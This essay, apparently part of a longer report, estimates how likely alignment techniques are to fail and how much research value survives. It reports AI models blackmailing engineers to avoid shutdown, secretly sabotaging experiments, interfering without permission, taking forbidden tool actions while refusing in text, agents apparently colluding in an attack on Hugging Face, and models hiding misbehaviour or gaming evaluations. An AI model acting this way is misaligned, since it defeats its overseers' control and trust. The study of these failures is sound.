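Christiano warns that training might also teach models to hide misbehaviour. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes a developer who catches a model cheating, regains control of it and trains it not to cheat. The model can then avoid the penalty either by behaving or by stopping the developer from noticing and regaining control. A weak model can't do the second, but a very powerful and widely used one might. Christiano thinks recent evidence has made this kind of failure look more likely.

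He worries even more about a model with long-term ambitions. Wide deployment would serve those ambitions, so the model would do whatever made it look aligned in evaluations. Training would then reinforce the ambitions and make the model more capable, instead of correcting its goals.

Some of these arguments have more support than others. Models already cheat to get reward, but a model with ambitions beyond its immediate task is still hypothetical. Christiano sees only a difference of scale between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one that would try to take over the US government. But he also says that current systems focus obsessively on their immediate task and would take over only if that helped with it. All the arguments also depend on developers being unable to see what a model is doing, so an estimator who has already raised p for weak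 supervision should raise it by less for hidden misbehaviour.

### Reasons for a lower p

The main case for a lower p is that progress has been gradual enough for developers to fix their methods as they go. Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage, because training one takes a lot of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth.

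This argument supports a lower chance of catastrophe more clearly than it supports a lower p. If developers notice that preference tuning is failing and switch to something else in time, they avoid a catastrophe, but the technique has still failed. The argument supports a lower p only if developers repair preference tuning itself.

Garriga-Alonso's other argument bears on p more directly. Models learn a great deal about human values from the text they first train on, so preference tuning only has to bring out what is already there. That should make the tuning less fragile, although human text also contains many stories in which AI systems turn on their makers.

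In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. p could be higher than this, because techniques can fail without causing extinction. If p were 0.3 and one failure in five led to extinction, the chance of extinction by this route would be 6%, which is within his range.

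The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a more specific reason for optimism in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He thinks alignment has kept improving even though models have arguably passed the level at which reliable human supervision could keep them safe. Preference tuning could have stalled at that point but apparently didn't. Barak connects this to the lack of significant scheming or collusion among models, which lets developers use some models to monitor others.

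If Barak is right, the most important argument for a high p has already failed its first test. But the "fake" graphs in his essay illustrate his intuitions and don't plot data. He also warns that if models did start scheming, even measuring their alignment would become hard, because they can often detect when someone is testing them. Since he wrote the essay in early 2026, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, apparently acting together, which makes it harder to assume that models won't collude. Barak also doesn't think alignment is improving fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes.

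### How much an experiment can show

Nobody can test preference tuning on the target system, because it doesn't exist yet. Researchers can test whether safety training carries over between settings, subjects and models that do exist. To decide how far a result should move p, an estimator can ask how likely the result would be if the techniques were going to fail by the time of the target system, and how likely it would be if they were going to hold. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio, L, which multiplies the odds of failure:

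new p / (1 − new p) = L × p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the odds are 1. A result with L = 0.8 changes them to 0.8, so the new p is 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. A result that is equally likely whether or not the techniques carry over has L = 1 and leaves p unchanged.

For most of the available experiments, L should be close to 1. Many pessimists expect preference tuning to work well while people can still judge the outputs, so they would have roughly predicted another success under those conditions. The values of L below are assumptions, chosen to show the size of change that seems reasonable.

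### From chat to tools

The clearest case of safety training that failed to carry over involves Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Nearly all of their safety training used ordinary chat conversations. When the models later worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks on their own, some of them blackmailed engineers in staged scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the chat training had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but left gaps when the models had tools. In those gaps, the models fell back on what they had learned from their original training text, possibly including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

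The researchers tested several fixes on Claude Sonnet 4, using scenarios where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before any fix, the model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar scenarios only reduced this to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

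A much smaller set of ordinary chats did just as well. In these chats, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. The AI had no tools and wasn't tempted to do anything itself, yet the training carried over to scenarios where it had tools and was tempted to misbehave. The team had an AI rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution more closely, and leaving out that step raised the misbehaviour rate to 19%. The results depended heavily on the content of the training, so the original failure doesn't show that chat training can't carry over to tool use.

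Other developers' models show similar gaps. Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models the same rules for handling financial transactions, first as chatbots and then with tools. Across 1,500 generated scenarios, both models followed the rules perfectly in text but broke them in up to 85% of cases when they had tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes refused a harmful request in text while making the forbidden tool call. In one case, a model's text stated that it had to follow data protection rules while it exported the protected data.

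This still happened in 219 (about 5%) of the roughly 4,500 harmful requests made when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised. The experiment makes failure fairly easy, since the basic instructions tell the models to use their tools and, in most of the domains tested, any call to a tool that accesses data counts as a violation. But it does show that a refusal in text is poor evidence of what an agent will do.

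Under the wording suggested above, the Claude 4 case counts as a failure of upkeep, because Anthropic repaired it with better training of the same general kind. Someone who had defined the technique as the chat dataset used in 2025 would have to record a failure to carry over. The case is evidence in both directions for p, so L = 1 seems about right. Safety training stopped working when developers started to use models differently, and nobody had prevented this, but the developers noticed and fixed it. However, the repair depended on seeing the misbehaviour in a test where it could do no harm, and that may not be possible with the target system.

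The estimate also depends on whether a repair lasts through later training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller model on documents about Claude's constitution, then gave it further reinforcement learning, and the benefit survived. But the reinforcement learning used environments designed to make the model less harmful, so it was unlikely to undo the repair. Training for other purposes could weaken it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) notes that after a model has been trained to have a particular trait, mixing earlier training material back in can restore its score on a hard science test but erodes the trait.

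### From one subject to others

If preference tuning only taught models what to do in familiar situations, it would probably fail in the unfamiliar ones that more capable systems will meet. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI by replacing 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one that had received the same amount of training without the replacement. The model trained on the new data did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it did better by an average of 9.1 percentage points.

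In a stricter version, all the replacement conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large improvement but still a low score. The models trained for beneficial traits were also harder to corrupt with later training, such as training to give unsafe medical advice.

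This is good evidence that preference tuning can teach something more general than a list of correct responses. It makes a low p somewhat more plausible, so L might be 0.9, which would lower an estimate of 0.50 to 0.47. A larger change would be hard to justify because people or AI judges could still assess what the models did. A model that had learned to look good to judges might also have improved on many of these tests.

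The study also gives a reason to treat alignment as several qualities, some of which may carry over when others don't. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between different alignment evaluations was only about 0.11, so a model's score on one doesn't usually help much in predicting its score on another. A technique may therefore keep working on the failures that developers measure after it has stopped working on those that could lead to a catastrophe.

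### From one model to another

The most relevant experiment would apply the same technique to several generations of models. The closest large study so far, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested methods on bigger models instead. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. They worked on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each proposed method had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip, and the agents couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model.

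For each of the ten failures, the top-ranked method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then took one of the leading methods for each failure and repeated its training on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements carried over. Optimising for only one test did not produce a method that generalised, so a developer who trains against a narrow measure could overestimate how well the work will last.

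All ten methods the study reported lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 points. These drops still passed the study's capabilities check because they were within its margin of error. If losses of that size were real and also appeared in frontier models, the methods might not meet the requirement for competitive work.

Another part of the study is closer to the situation developers will face, in which a weaker system helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general capability index (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. With about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 didn't start from nothing, because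 the early version had already received some alignment training. The two-point capability gap is also small compared with the gap between a human and a superhuman system.

Chen and colleagues say their results cover only failures that someone can already measure. Another version of the paper has this limit in its title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An L of 0.9 seems reasonable here too. The methods carried over to larger models, as an optimist would expect, but a pessimist who expects problems to start when nobody can measure the failure would have predicted the same result.

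Other experiments found that a change of model can be enough to spoil a technique. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a method that trains a model on specially prepared documents, before its final stages of training, to limit later misbehaviour. The researchers tried it on three sizes of model from the same family, Nemotron 3:

| Parameters | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 billion | Not consistently effective |
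| 120 billion | Effective |
| 550 billion | Less misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations, but no notable change in familiar ones |

The method's settings were chosen to suit the 120-billion-parameter model, which probably explains much of the difference. Size alone can't be the reason, because the method did worse on both the smaller and the larger model. Choosing new settings for each model might restore the effect, in which case the loss would belong in h.

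*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested consistency training, which teaches a model to respond in the same way when irrelevant details of a request change. Across 602 runs on seven models, the effects varied so much that the main measure was how often the training reduced misalignment. In some cases it strengthened bad behaviour that a model already had. New settings may not fix that, because the method preserves a model's existing tendencies. Neither study's method is preference tuning, so together they might justify only an L of 1.1, which moves p from 0.50 to 0.52.

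Comparing successive commercial models covers a longer period but provides weaker evidence about any one technique. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores for beneficial traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking, although openness to correction remained a relative weakness of recent models. OpenAI changed many things between these models, so the trend shows that its whole approach, including any new methods, kept working.

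Results on newly devised tests are more mixed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports tests for other failures, run after Anthropic had largely eliminated blackmail in its original scenarios. In one scenario, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Anthropic's models never did so secretly, but they sometimes interfered without permission and then admitted it. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5.

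Twenty runs are too few to rank the models, and the researchers had developed the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results still don't look like steady improvement from one generation to the next. The gap between Gemini and the other models is also weak evidence against the claim by Christiano's reader that differences in developers' alignment efforts have no visible effect.

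Another result suggests that overall scores could hide the most dangerous failures. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) measured 37 kinds of behaviour and found that models that did better on one tended to do better on most of the others. Only self-preservation, one of the behaviours that matter most for a takeover, ran against this pattern. The study lists tracking successive releases as future work.

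### Settling on a number

Multiplying the assumed ratios gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.89. Someone who started at p = 0.50 would end at 0.47, and someone who started at 0.30 would end at 0.28. Even this may overstate the effect, because both encouraging studies covered only cases where someone could tell whether the model had behaved well.

Anyone who starts from Christiano's 20–30% should make an even smaller adjustment, or none. He wrote after the attack on Hugging Face, so he had probably already seen much of this evidence, and adjusting for it again would count it twice.

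A better experiment could change p much more. Researchers could apply one method to several generations of models, using tasks where the researchers know the correct answers but the judges used in training can't work them out. They would update the data and settings for each model, then check whether it behaved well or only appeared to. If the method got steadily worse as the models became more capable than their judges, L might be 3, and p would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. If the method kept working, L might be 1/3, and p would fall to 0.25.

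Until someone has results like these, a range for p is easier to defend than a single value. The weight falls linearly as p rises, so an estimator who can't choose between 0.2 and 0.6 can use their average, 0.4. With R = 0.4 and no other discounts, 100 researchers count as 88 at p = 0.2 and 64 at p = 0.6. At p = 0.4 they count as 76, the average of 88 and 64.

This shortcut fails if R varies with p. Someone who expects a severe breakdown may also expect it to destroy more of what researchers have learned. If p = 0.2 goes with R = 0.5, and p = 0.6 goes with R = 0.2, the headcounts are 90 and 52, which average 71. Averaging p and R first would give 74.

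## Estimating what survives when the techniques fail

A direct guess at the retained share, R, is hard to defend because a breakdown could make a group's methods useless while leaving its software almost as useful as before. If advisers split the group's value into parts, they can debate more specific estimates.

### Four parts of a group's value

Techniques are methods, such as a procedure for training a model on human judgements. Skills are what each researcher knows how to do. Tools and infrastructure are the training code, test suites and other software. Institutional knowledge is what people know only as a team, including which ideas have failed and who can fix a broken training run.

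Each part has a share, s, of the group's value while the techniques still work. It also has a survival rate, v, which is how much of that value remains after they fail. Multiplying the two for each part and adding the results gives the retained share:

R = Σ (s × v)

These inputs are all assumptions:

| Part | Share (s) | Survival rate (v) | s × v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Skills | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
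| Tools and infrastructure | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Institutional knowledge | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.40 |

With p = 0.25, this value of R produces the weight of 0.85 per researcher given earlier. The survival rates leave out ordinary ageing, which should be counted in h.

A survival rate of zero for techniques may be too low. A method that no longer makes the most capable models safer could still work on the weaker models that developers run alongside them. If techniques keep 0.2 of their value, R rises by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, to 0.48, and 100 researchers count as 87 instead of 85.

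That is a small difference because a change in R changes the weight by only p times that amount. Raising R by 0.1 adds 2.5 researchers per hundred at p = 0.25 and 5 at p = 0.5. The more someone expects the techniques to fail, the more effort they should put into estimating R.

### When the parts need one another

Adding up the values of the parts assumes that each part keeps its value even if the others are lost. To test this, an estimator can ask an adviser how much of the group's value would disappear if it lost one part and kept the rest. If the adviser says 80% for the skills and 60% for the tools, the parts must depend on each other, because the losses add up to more than 100%.

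A weighted geometric mean allows for this. It multiplies the survival rates together, each raised to the power of its share:

R = 0.2^0.4 × 0.7^0.3 × 0.6^0.2 × 0.7^0.1 = 0.41

The sum for the same inputs was 0.48. The geometric mean is lower because a part that survives well can't fully make up for one that survives badly.

The formula gives strange results when techniques lose everything. At a survival rate of 0.01, R drops to 0.12, and at zero, R is zero however much else survives. The main reason to value skills and tools after a breakdown is that people could use them on a replacement method, so an R of zero would make sense only if nobody ever found one.

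The geometric mean usually works better when applied only to the parts that survive. In the first example, skills, tools and institutional knowledge have a combined share of 0.6. Their weighted geometric mean is 0.66, so R is 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.40, the same as the sum. The two methods agree because the three parts survive at similar rates. If skills survived at only 0.1, the sum would give 0.22 and the geometric mean 0.15. The lower figure reflects the fact that good software is worth less when hardly anyone is left to use it. The simple sum is good enough unless one of the surviving parts has a much lower survival rate than the others.

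### What carries over to a different kind of system

Preference tuning might fail because the target system is not a language model like today's. The system could, for example, gain most of its abilities by updating a store of memories, or consist of many agents that achieve far more together than any could alone. An estimator then has to ask which research depends on how language models work.

Black-box evaluations should survive best. They test only a system's behavior, so a test for dangerous capabilities or scheming could run unchanged on a very different system. Much of the software around them, such as agents that audit a model automatically, should also survive.

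Research on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, would carry over badly. If the new system doesn't reason in words people can read, there is no chain of thought to study. A few general methods might have counterparts, such as rerunning a system from partway through a task to see which steps affect the outcome.

Interpretability is harder to judge. Many of its methods break a model's activity into components, only a few of which are active at any moment. This should also work on other systems, because no general system needs everything it knows for a single task. Some researchers suspect that different AI systems learn similar internal representations of the world. If they are right, people could translate what happens inside a new system into terms they already understand from language models. Methods that steer a model by altering its internal activity seem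 less likely to carry over.

An experiment's design can also remain useful after its results stop applying. Researchers sometimes train a model to have a hidden flaw and then check whether a second team can find it. They could repeat this with any system they can train, and might reuse the same training environments. The second team might do better or worse than before, but researchers wouldn't have to design the experiment again.

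However, a test that still runs may no longer give informative results. A questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about a system that generalises differently from its training or is better at noticing that someone is testing it. The survival rate for tools therefore has to cover how informative their results remain as well as whether they run.

How much survives also depends on why the techniques fail. If preference tuning fails because judges can't keep up with the models or because models game their training, black-box evaluations would share that weakness and do much worse than if only the systems' design had changed.

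R applies only if the techniques have failed, so the estimator should average it over the ways they could fail. Suppose tools keep 0.8 of their value if the target system is of a new kind and 0.4 if judges can no longer assess it. If the two failures are equally likely, the survival rate for tools is 0.6, as in the table.

### Help from models that are already aligned

Techniques could also keep some value through the models they have already shaped. If language models do much of the work of building a very different successor, a misaligned model might sabotage safety research or steer the successor towards its own goals, while a trustworthy one could monitor the new system and help people oversee it. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is a modest example of one model helping to align another.

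Besides not scheming, the AI helpers have to try hard at tasks whose results nobody can easily check, and report when they have not succeeded. A model that confidently states, without good grounds, that its successor is safe could do a lot of damage even with no hostile intent.

This kind of help counts as surviving value in the techniques. An estimate of the survival rate is the chance that tuning still worked on the models that did most of the helping, multiplied by the share of the techniques' value that such help would preserve. If the first is 0.5 and the second 0.4, the survival rate is 0.2, which gives the R of 0.48 calculated above. If tuning broke down several generations before the target system, the helping models would be unreliable and the rate should be close to zero.

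Aligned models could also speed up the development of dangerous systems, since they would be better assistants for everyone. Someone who thinks this cancels out the benefit should leave the survival rate for techniques at zero.

### The dispute over early RLHF research

Christiano started working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017, and in 2023 he defended his decision to do so. His defence is relevant to R because he never expected simple versions of RLHF to be enough. He thought they would run into difficulties because the consequences of an AI system's actions are hard to evaluate, and because a system might turn on people too quickly for anyone to correct it.

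He argued that researchers struggle to make progress on harder problems until someone has implemented the basic solutions. Before RLHF existed, a warning that it would fail subtly persuaded few people, because nobody had built it or seen it fail. Once people had a working version, they could study what actually went wrong.

Later proposals also use many of the same components. In debate, for example, AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges between them, so the systems still have to learn from expensive human judgements, as they do in RLHF. Christiano added that turning a theory into a working system teaches people how to do it again, even if the next method is completely different.

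If Christiano is right, R could be high for the people who first made preference tuning work. The argument is weaker for an engineer who applies a standard method to one more product, because the field learns much less from that. Christiano doesn't count every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment. He prefers work on clear failures, such as getting correct answers from models in subjects where people can't easily judge the results. A group that does such work should get higher survival rates than one that mostly makes a chatbot's tone more pleasant.

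Critics object that RLHF made AI products more useful and so sped up the race to build more capable ones. One of them told Christiano that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that its success was mostly due to RLHF. Christiano answered that people would soon have noticed anyway how capable language models had become. He also thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well.

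Their disagreement narrowed when the critic explained that he meant $10 billion out of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. He guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that RLHF had no good substitute, because it behaved so badly at launch that he considered it unviable as a product. But he was relying on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

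Neither side offered more than rough estimates, and a delay in weeks doesn't translate directly into a weight. The dispute still matters for R, because harm from faster progress occurs whether or not the techniques hold. Suppose this harm, c, equals half of what the group's work would be worth if the techniques held and did no harm. With the original R of 0.4, the values are:

| Scenario | Value without the harm | Value with c = 0.5 |
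|---|---|---|
| Techniques hold | 1 | 0.5 |
| Techniques fail | 0.4 | −0.1 |

R is the second row divided by the first, so it becomes −0.1 / 0.5 = −0.2. A negative R makes the discount larger than p. At p = 0.25, the discount is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, so the naive rule of subtracting p would discount too little.

The harm also halves the group's aim, since the work is worth less even if everything carries over. The weight is therefore 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which equals the original 0.85 minus 0.5. An estimator who enters R = −0.1 but leaves aim at 1 gets 0.73, because that calculation counts the harm only in the case where the techniques fail.

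Christiano also argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway. That doesn't justify a higher weight, because an effective headcount ignores whether others would have done the same work, and it should do so for harm as well as for benefits. It may be clearer to report the harm separately from the headcount, because a reader who sees 100 researchers counted as 35 can't tell whether they achieve little or achieve a lot with serious side effects.

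### Skills count only if people move

A survival rate of 0.7 for skills holds only if most of the researchers would go on to do useful work on catastrophic failure, and they might not. An engineer who leaves a tuning team to improve a search engine keeps her skills, but they no longer help prevent a catastrophe.

The survival rate for skills depends on the chance that a researcher moves to relevant work, m, the share of their skill that is usable there, u, and the time they have left after retraining. If the target system arrives T months after the techniques fail and retraining takes t months, then

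v = m × u × (1 − t/T)

If m = 0.5, u = 0.8, T = 18 and t = 6, the survival rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 12/18 = 0.27, well below the 0.7 in the table. This lowers R from 0.40 to 0.27, so at p = 0.25, 100 researchers count for 82 instead of 85.

The formula assumes that people contribute nothing while they retrain. If they improved steadily and averaged half their eventual output during those six months, they would lose only three months of work, and the survival rate would be 0.33.

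The amount of warning also matters, especially when it is short:

| Months between failure and target system | Survival rate for skills | R |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 0 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 36 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Some failures would appear only in the target system, when it is too late to retrain anyone. If half of all failures came with 18 months' warning and half came with none, R would be the average of 0.27 and 0.19, or 0.23.

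Moving can also make people more valuable than they were. If someone leaves work with a low aim for work with a high one, the survival rate has to include the improvement:

v = m × u × (1 − t/T) × (new aim / old aim)

The earlier example set the product staff's aim at 0.2. If half of them moved to work with an aim of 1, their skills would have a survival rate of 0.27 × 5 = 1.33. R would rise to 0.59, because the breakdown would have pushed people out of work that was only slightly relevant to catastrophic failure.

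This makes less difference than it seems to. At p = 0.25, the effective headcount of 500 such staff rises only from 82 to 90, because their present aim still limits how much they count. Assuming that half of them would move is also generous, because companies employ them to improve products. If only one in ten moved, the survival rate would be 0.27 and R would return to its original value.

### How far skills carry from one job to another

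No study seems to have followed alignment researchers after their methods failed. Labour economists have studied what other workers lose when they change jobs, and their findings give some idea of the usable share, u.

Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, offers a theory of why people lose anything when they change jobs if their skills are useful elsewhere. In his example, a manager at a tax-software start-up needs to know some tax law, economics and programming. Many firms want each of these skills, but few want all of them in the same proportions. A manager who leaves will probably find a job that uses only some of what he knows.

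In the model, a worker has amounts A and B of two skills, and each firm puts a weight λ on the first and 1 − λ on the second. What the worker can earn there is

y = λA + (1 − λ)B

A worker who moves from a firm with weight λ₁ to one with weight λ₂ loses (λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B). The loss is large if the worker is much better at one skill than the other and the new employer puts much less weight on that skill.

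To apply this to alignment, suppose a researcher has 8 units of skill at running large training jobs and 3 at designing tests for deception. Her current team, which does tuning, gives training jobs a weight of 0.8 and test design 0.2, so she is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7. An AI control team gives training jobs a weight of 0.4, so she would be worth 5 there and u would be 5/7, or 0.71. On a team that gives them a weight of 0.6, she would be worth 6 and u would be 0.86.

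Lazear shows that the loss is smaller in a thick market, where a worker has more job offers and can pick the closest match. The market for machine-learning engineers is thick, so most people who do preference tuning could find another job that uses their skills. But few of those jobs concern catastrophic failure, and every attractive offer from elsewhere lowers m. R depends on the much thinner market for work on replacement methods.

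The model also predicts that people who expect to stay in their jobs will specialise more and lose more if they have to leave. A long-serving specialist in one company's training pipeline may therefore have a lower u than a colleague who always planned to move on. Lazear also allows that a worker who has prepared for the wider market can gain by leaving a job that suited him badly. Someone who trained to study deception but ended up tuning chatbots could have a u above 1.

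Lazear's paper is mainly theoretical. In *How General is Human Capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2008) measured what happens to wages, using the job histories of more than 100,000 workers in Germany from 1975 to 2001. They limited their analysis to men. They judged how similar two occupations were from surveys in which employees reported which of 19 tasks they performed, such as repairing, teaching or planning. By this measure, bakers and cooks were very similar, while bankers and unskilled construction workers were the least similar.

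They then estimated that a highly educated worker who had to leave an occupation after ten years would lose 12.3% of his wage if he moved to a similar occupation and 30.1% if he moved to a distant one. Both figures are lower bounds, because they leave out the loss of a job that suited him particularly well. If wages reflect what a person can contribute, u is at most about 0.88 for a similar occupation and 0.70 for a distant one, so the assumed 0.8 is about midway between these limits.

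However, part of a wage pays for abilities that the worker had before he started. We can also use the estimates to calculate roughly how much he keeps of what he learned on the job. In the regression behind the two figures, ten uninterrupted years in an occupation add about 0.50 to the logarithm of his wage. General experience accounts for 0.17 of this, skill at particular tasks for 0.23 and knowledge of that one occupation for 0.10. Subtracting the loss of 0.123 from a short move leaves about 75% of the gain, and subtracting the loss of 0.301 from a long move leaves about 40%.

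The right range depends on what the estimator counts as skill. If the skills share includes a researcher's general ability and university education, 0.70 to 0.88 is the better guide. If it includes only what people learned by tuning models, 0.40 to 0.75 is more suitable and 0.8 is too high. Lowering u to 0.6 reduces R only from 0.27 to 0.25, so the choice of range matters less than whether people move at all.

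Alignment researchers may lose less than these workers. The study divides the economy into 64 occupations, so someone who went from preference tuning to AI control would probably not count as changing occupation. Workers who did change occupation also moved to ones with more similar tasks than chance would predict, and this tendency grew with experience, particularly among the highly educated. The published version of *How general is human capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010) attributes up to 52% of wage growth to skill at tasks, which carries over to jobs with similar tasks.

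But a wage measures what an employer will pay for someone, which may have little to do with their contribution to safety. An engineer could keep her full salary on a new alignment team even if her best-paid skill, making training runs cheaper, does nothing to solve the problem that made preference tuning fail. The study supports treating skills as largely portable, but it doesn't measure how useful they would be against a new kind of failure.

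### What a team forgets when it breaks up

An organization can lose knowledge even if no individual forgets anything. The best-known measurements of this loss come from factories, where economists can compare how much labour it takes to build each new ship or aircraft.

Evidence from American shipyards in the Second World War is a poor basis for assuming a low survival rate. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, used it to show that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much less forgetting when he re-examined the case using National Archives records, which let him control for changes in the mix of ships. He concluded that the true rate of depreciation "may well be zero".

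The evidence from aircraft is stronger. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied the 250 Lockheed TriStars built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th aircraft needed only about one-sixth as much direct labour as the first. Labour per aircraft then rose, although a firm that never lost experience should have kept improving. Benkard considered other explanations, including a strike in 1977, and found support for the idea that Lockheed was losing experience. He also found that experience carried over only partly from one version of the aircraft to the next.

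Benkard's explanation is that Lockheed's experience lay mostly in its workers. Production varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, and Lockheed laid people off when orders fell. When orders recovered, it often couldn't get the same people back and had to train new ones. A union agreement made this worse by giving senior workers rights to other people's jobs, so one opening could move as many as ten people into new positions.

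An AI company is unlikely to have such an agreement, and its lessons may be easier to preserve. Benkard contrasts aircraft production, where workers improve by repeating a task, with industries such as semiconductors, where engineers gradually fine-tune the process. Training an AI model is more like making semiconductors, because much of what a team learns ends up in its code and settings. A layoff would therefore destroy less knowledge, though a settings file rarely records why earlier attempts failed.

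These studies measure how fast knowledge fades while production continues. Most of that loss would happen even if the techniques kept working, so it belongs in h. Benkard's account of how companies lose experience when the people who have it leave is more useful for R. If a company disbands its tuning team when the techniques fail, its researchers may find relevant work elsewhere while the team's shared knowledge disappears.

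The survival rate of 0.7 for institutional knowledge therefore holds only if the team stays together. If there is a 50% chance that it does, and no institutional knowledge survives a split, the expected rate is 0.35. Combined with the earlier rate of 0.27 for skills, this lowers R to about 0.24. If the company moved the whole team to a replacement method and retrained everyone within a month, the rate for skills would be 0.8 × 17/18 = 0.76, the rate for institutional knowledge would stay at 0.7, and R would be 0.42. The researchers and the failure are the same in both cases, so much of R depends on what their employer does next.

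## Spreading the loss over several generations of models

The earlier calculations simply assumed a value of 0.8 for gradual survival, h. An estimator can instead work it out from the share of value that the work loses with each generation, δ, and the number of generations until the target system, G:

h = (1 − δ)^G

If work loses 5.4% of its value with each model generation and the target system is four generations away, the fraction of value that remains is h = 0.946⁴ = 0.80. The loss compounds because each generation's percentage applies to the value left after the previous one. Adding the four losses instead gives h = 0.78, which is close enough here, but at 30% a generation it would give an impossible total loss of 120%.

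Ageing and breakdown need separate treatment even when they lead to the same average value. A group whose work loses 5.6% of its remaining value in each of five generations ends up with 75% for certain. A group whose work never ages but has a 25% chance of becoming worthless is also worth 75% on average, though it will keep either all of its value or none. If skills and tools preserve 40% of the value after a breakdown (R = 0.4), the second group's average rises to 85%, while the first stays at 75% because R only applies to breakdown.

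### Setting the loss per generation

Nobody appears to have measured δ for alignment work, but a team could estimate it from its own records. Suppose a set of tests for deception took 200 working days to build and would take 10 to adapt to the next model. If someone will adapt them, the team loses 10 days' worth of work when the model changes, and δ is 5%. If nobody will adapt them, and they are useless without it, δ is 100%. The rate therefore depends on how likely a company is to continue a line of research, as well as on how fast models change.

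The 10 days of upkeep should count toward the headcount for the year when the work is done. Crediting the original builders with the full value of the updated tests would count those days twice.

### Counting the generations

G is the number of months until the target system divided by the number of months in a generation. Both are hard to determine, but the length of a generation is harder because companies now release models so often.

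The research organisation Epoch AI publishes model release dates alongside scores on its Capabilities Index. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. By April 2026 it had also released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5, about one every two months. Anthropic released five successors to Claude Opus 4 in just over a year. The pace hasn't slowed since. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026 and replaced a model from September, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

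Some releases score about the same as their predecessors. GPT-5.1 scored 149.8 on Epoch's index, slightly below GPT-5's 150.0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.9 points more than Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 added only 0.8. Treating every release as a full generation would apply the same depreciation to each.

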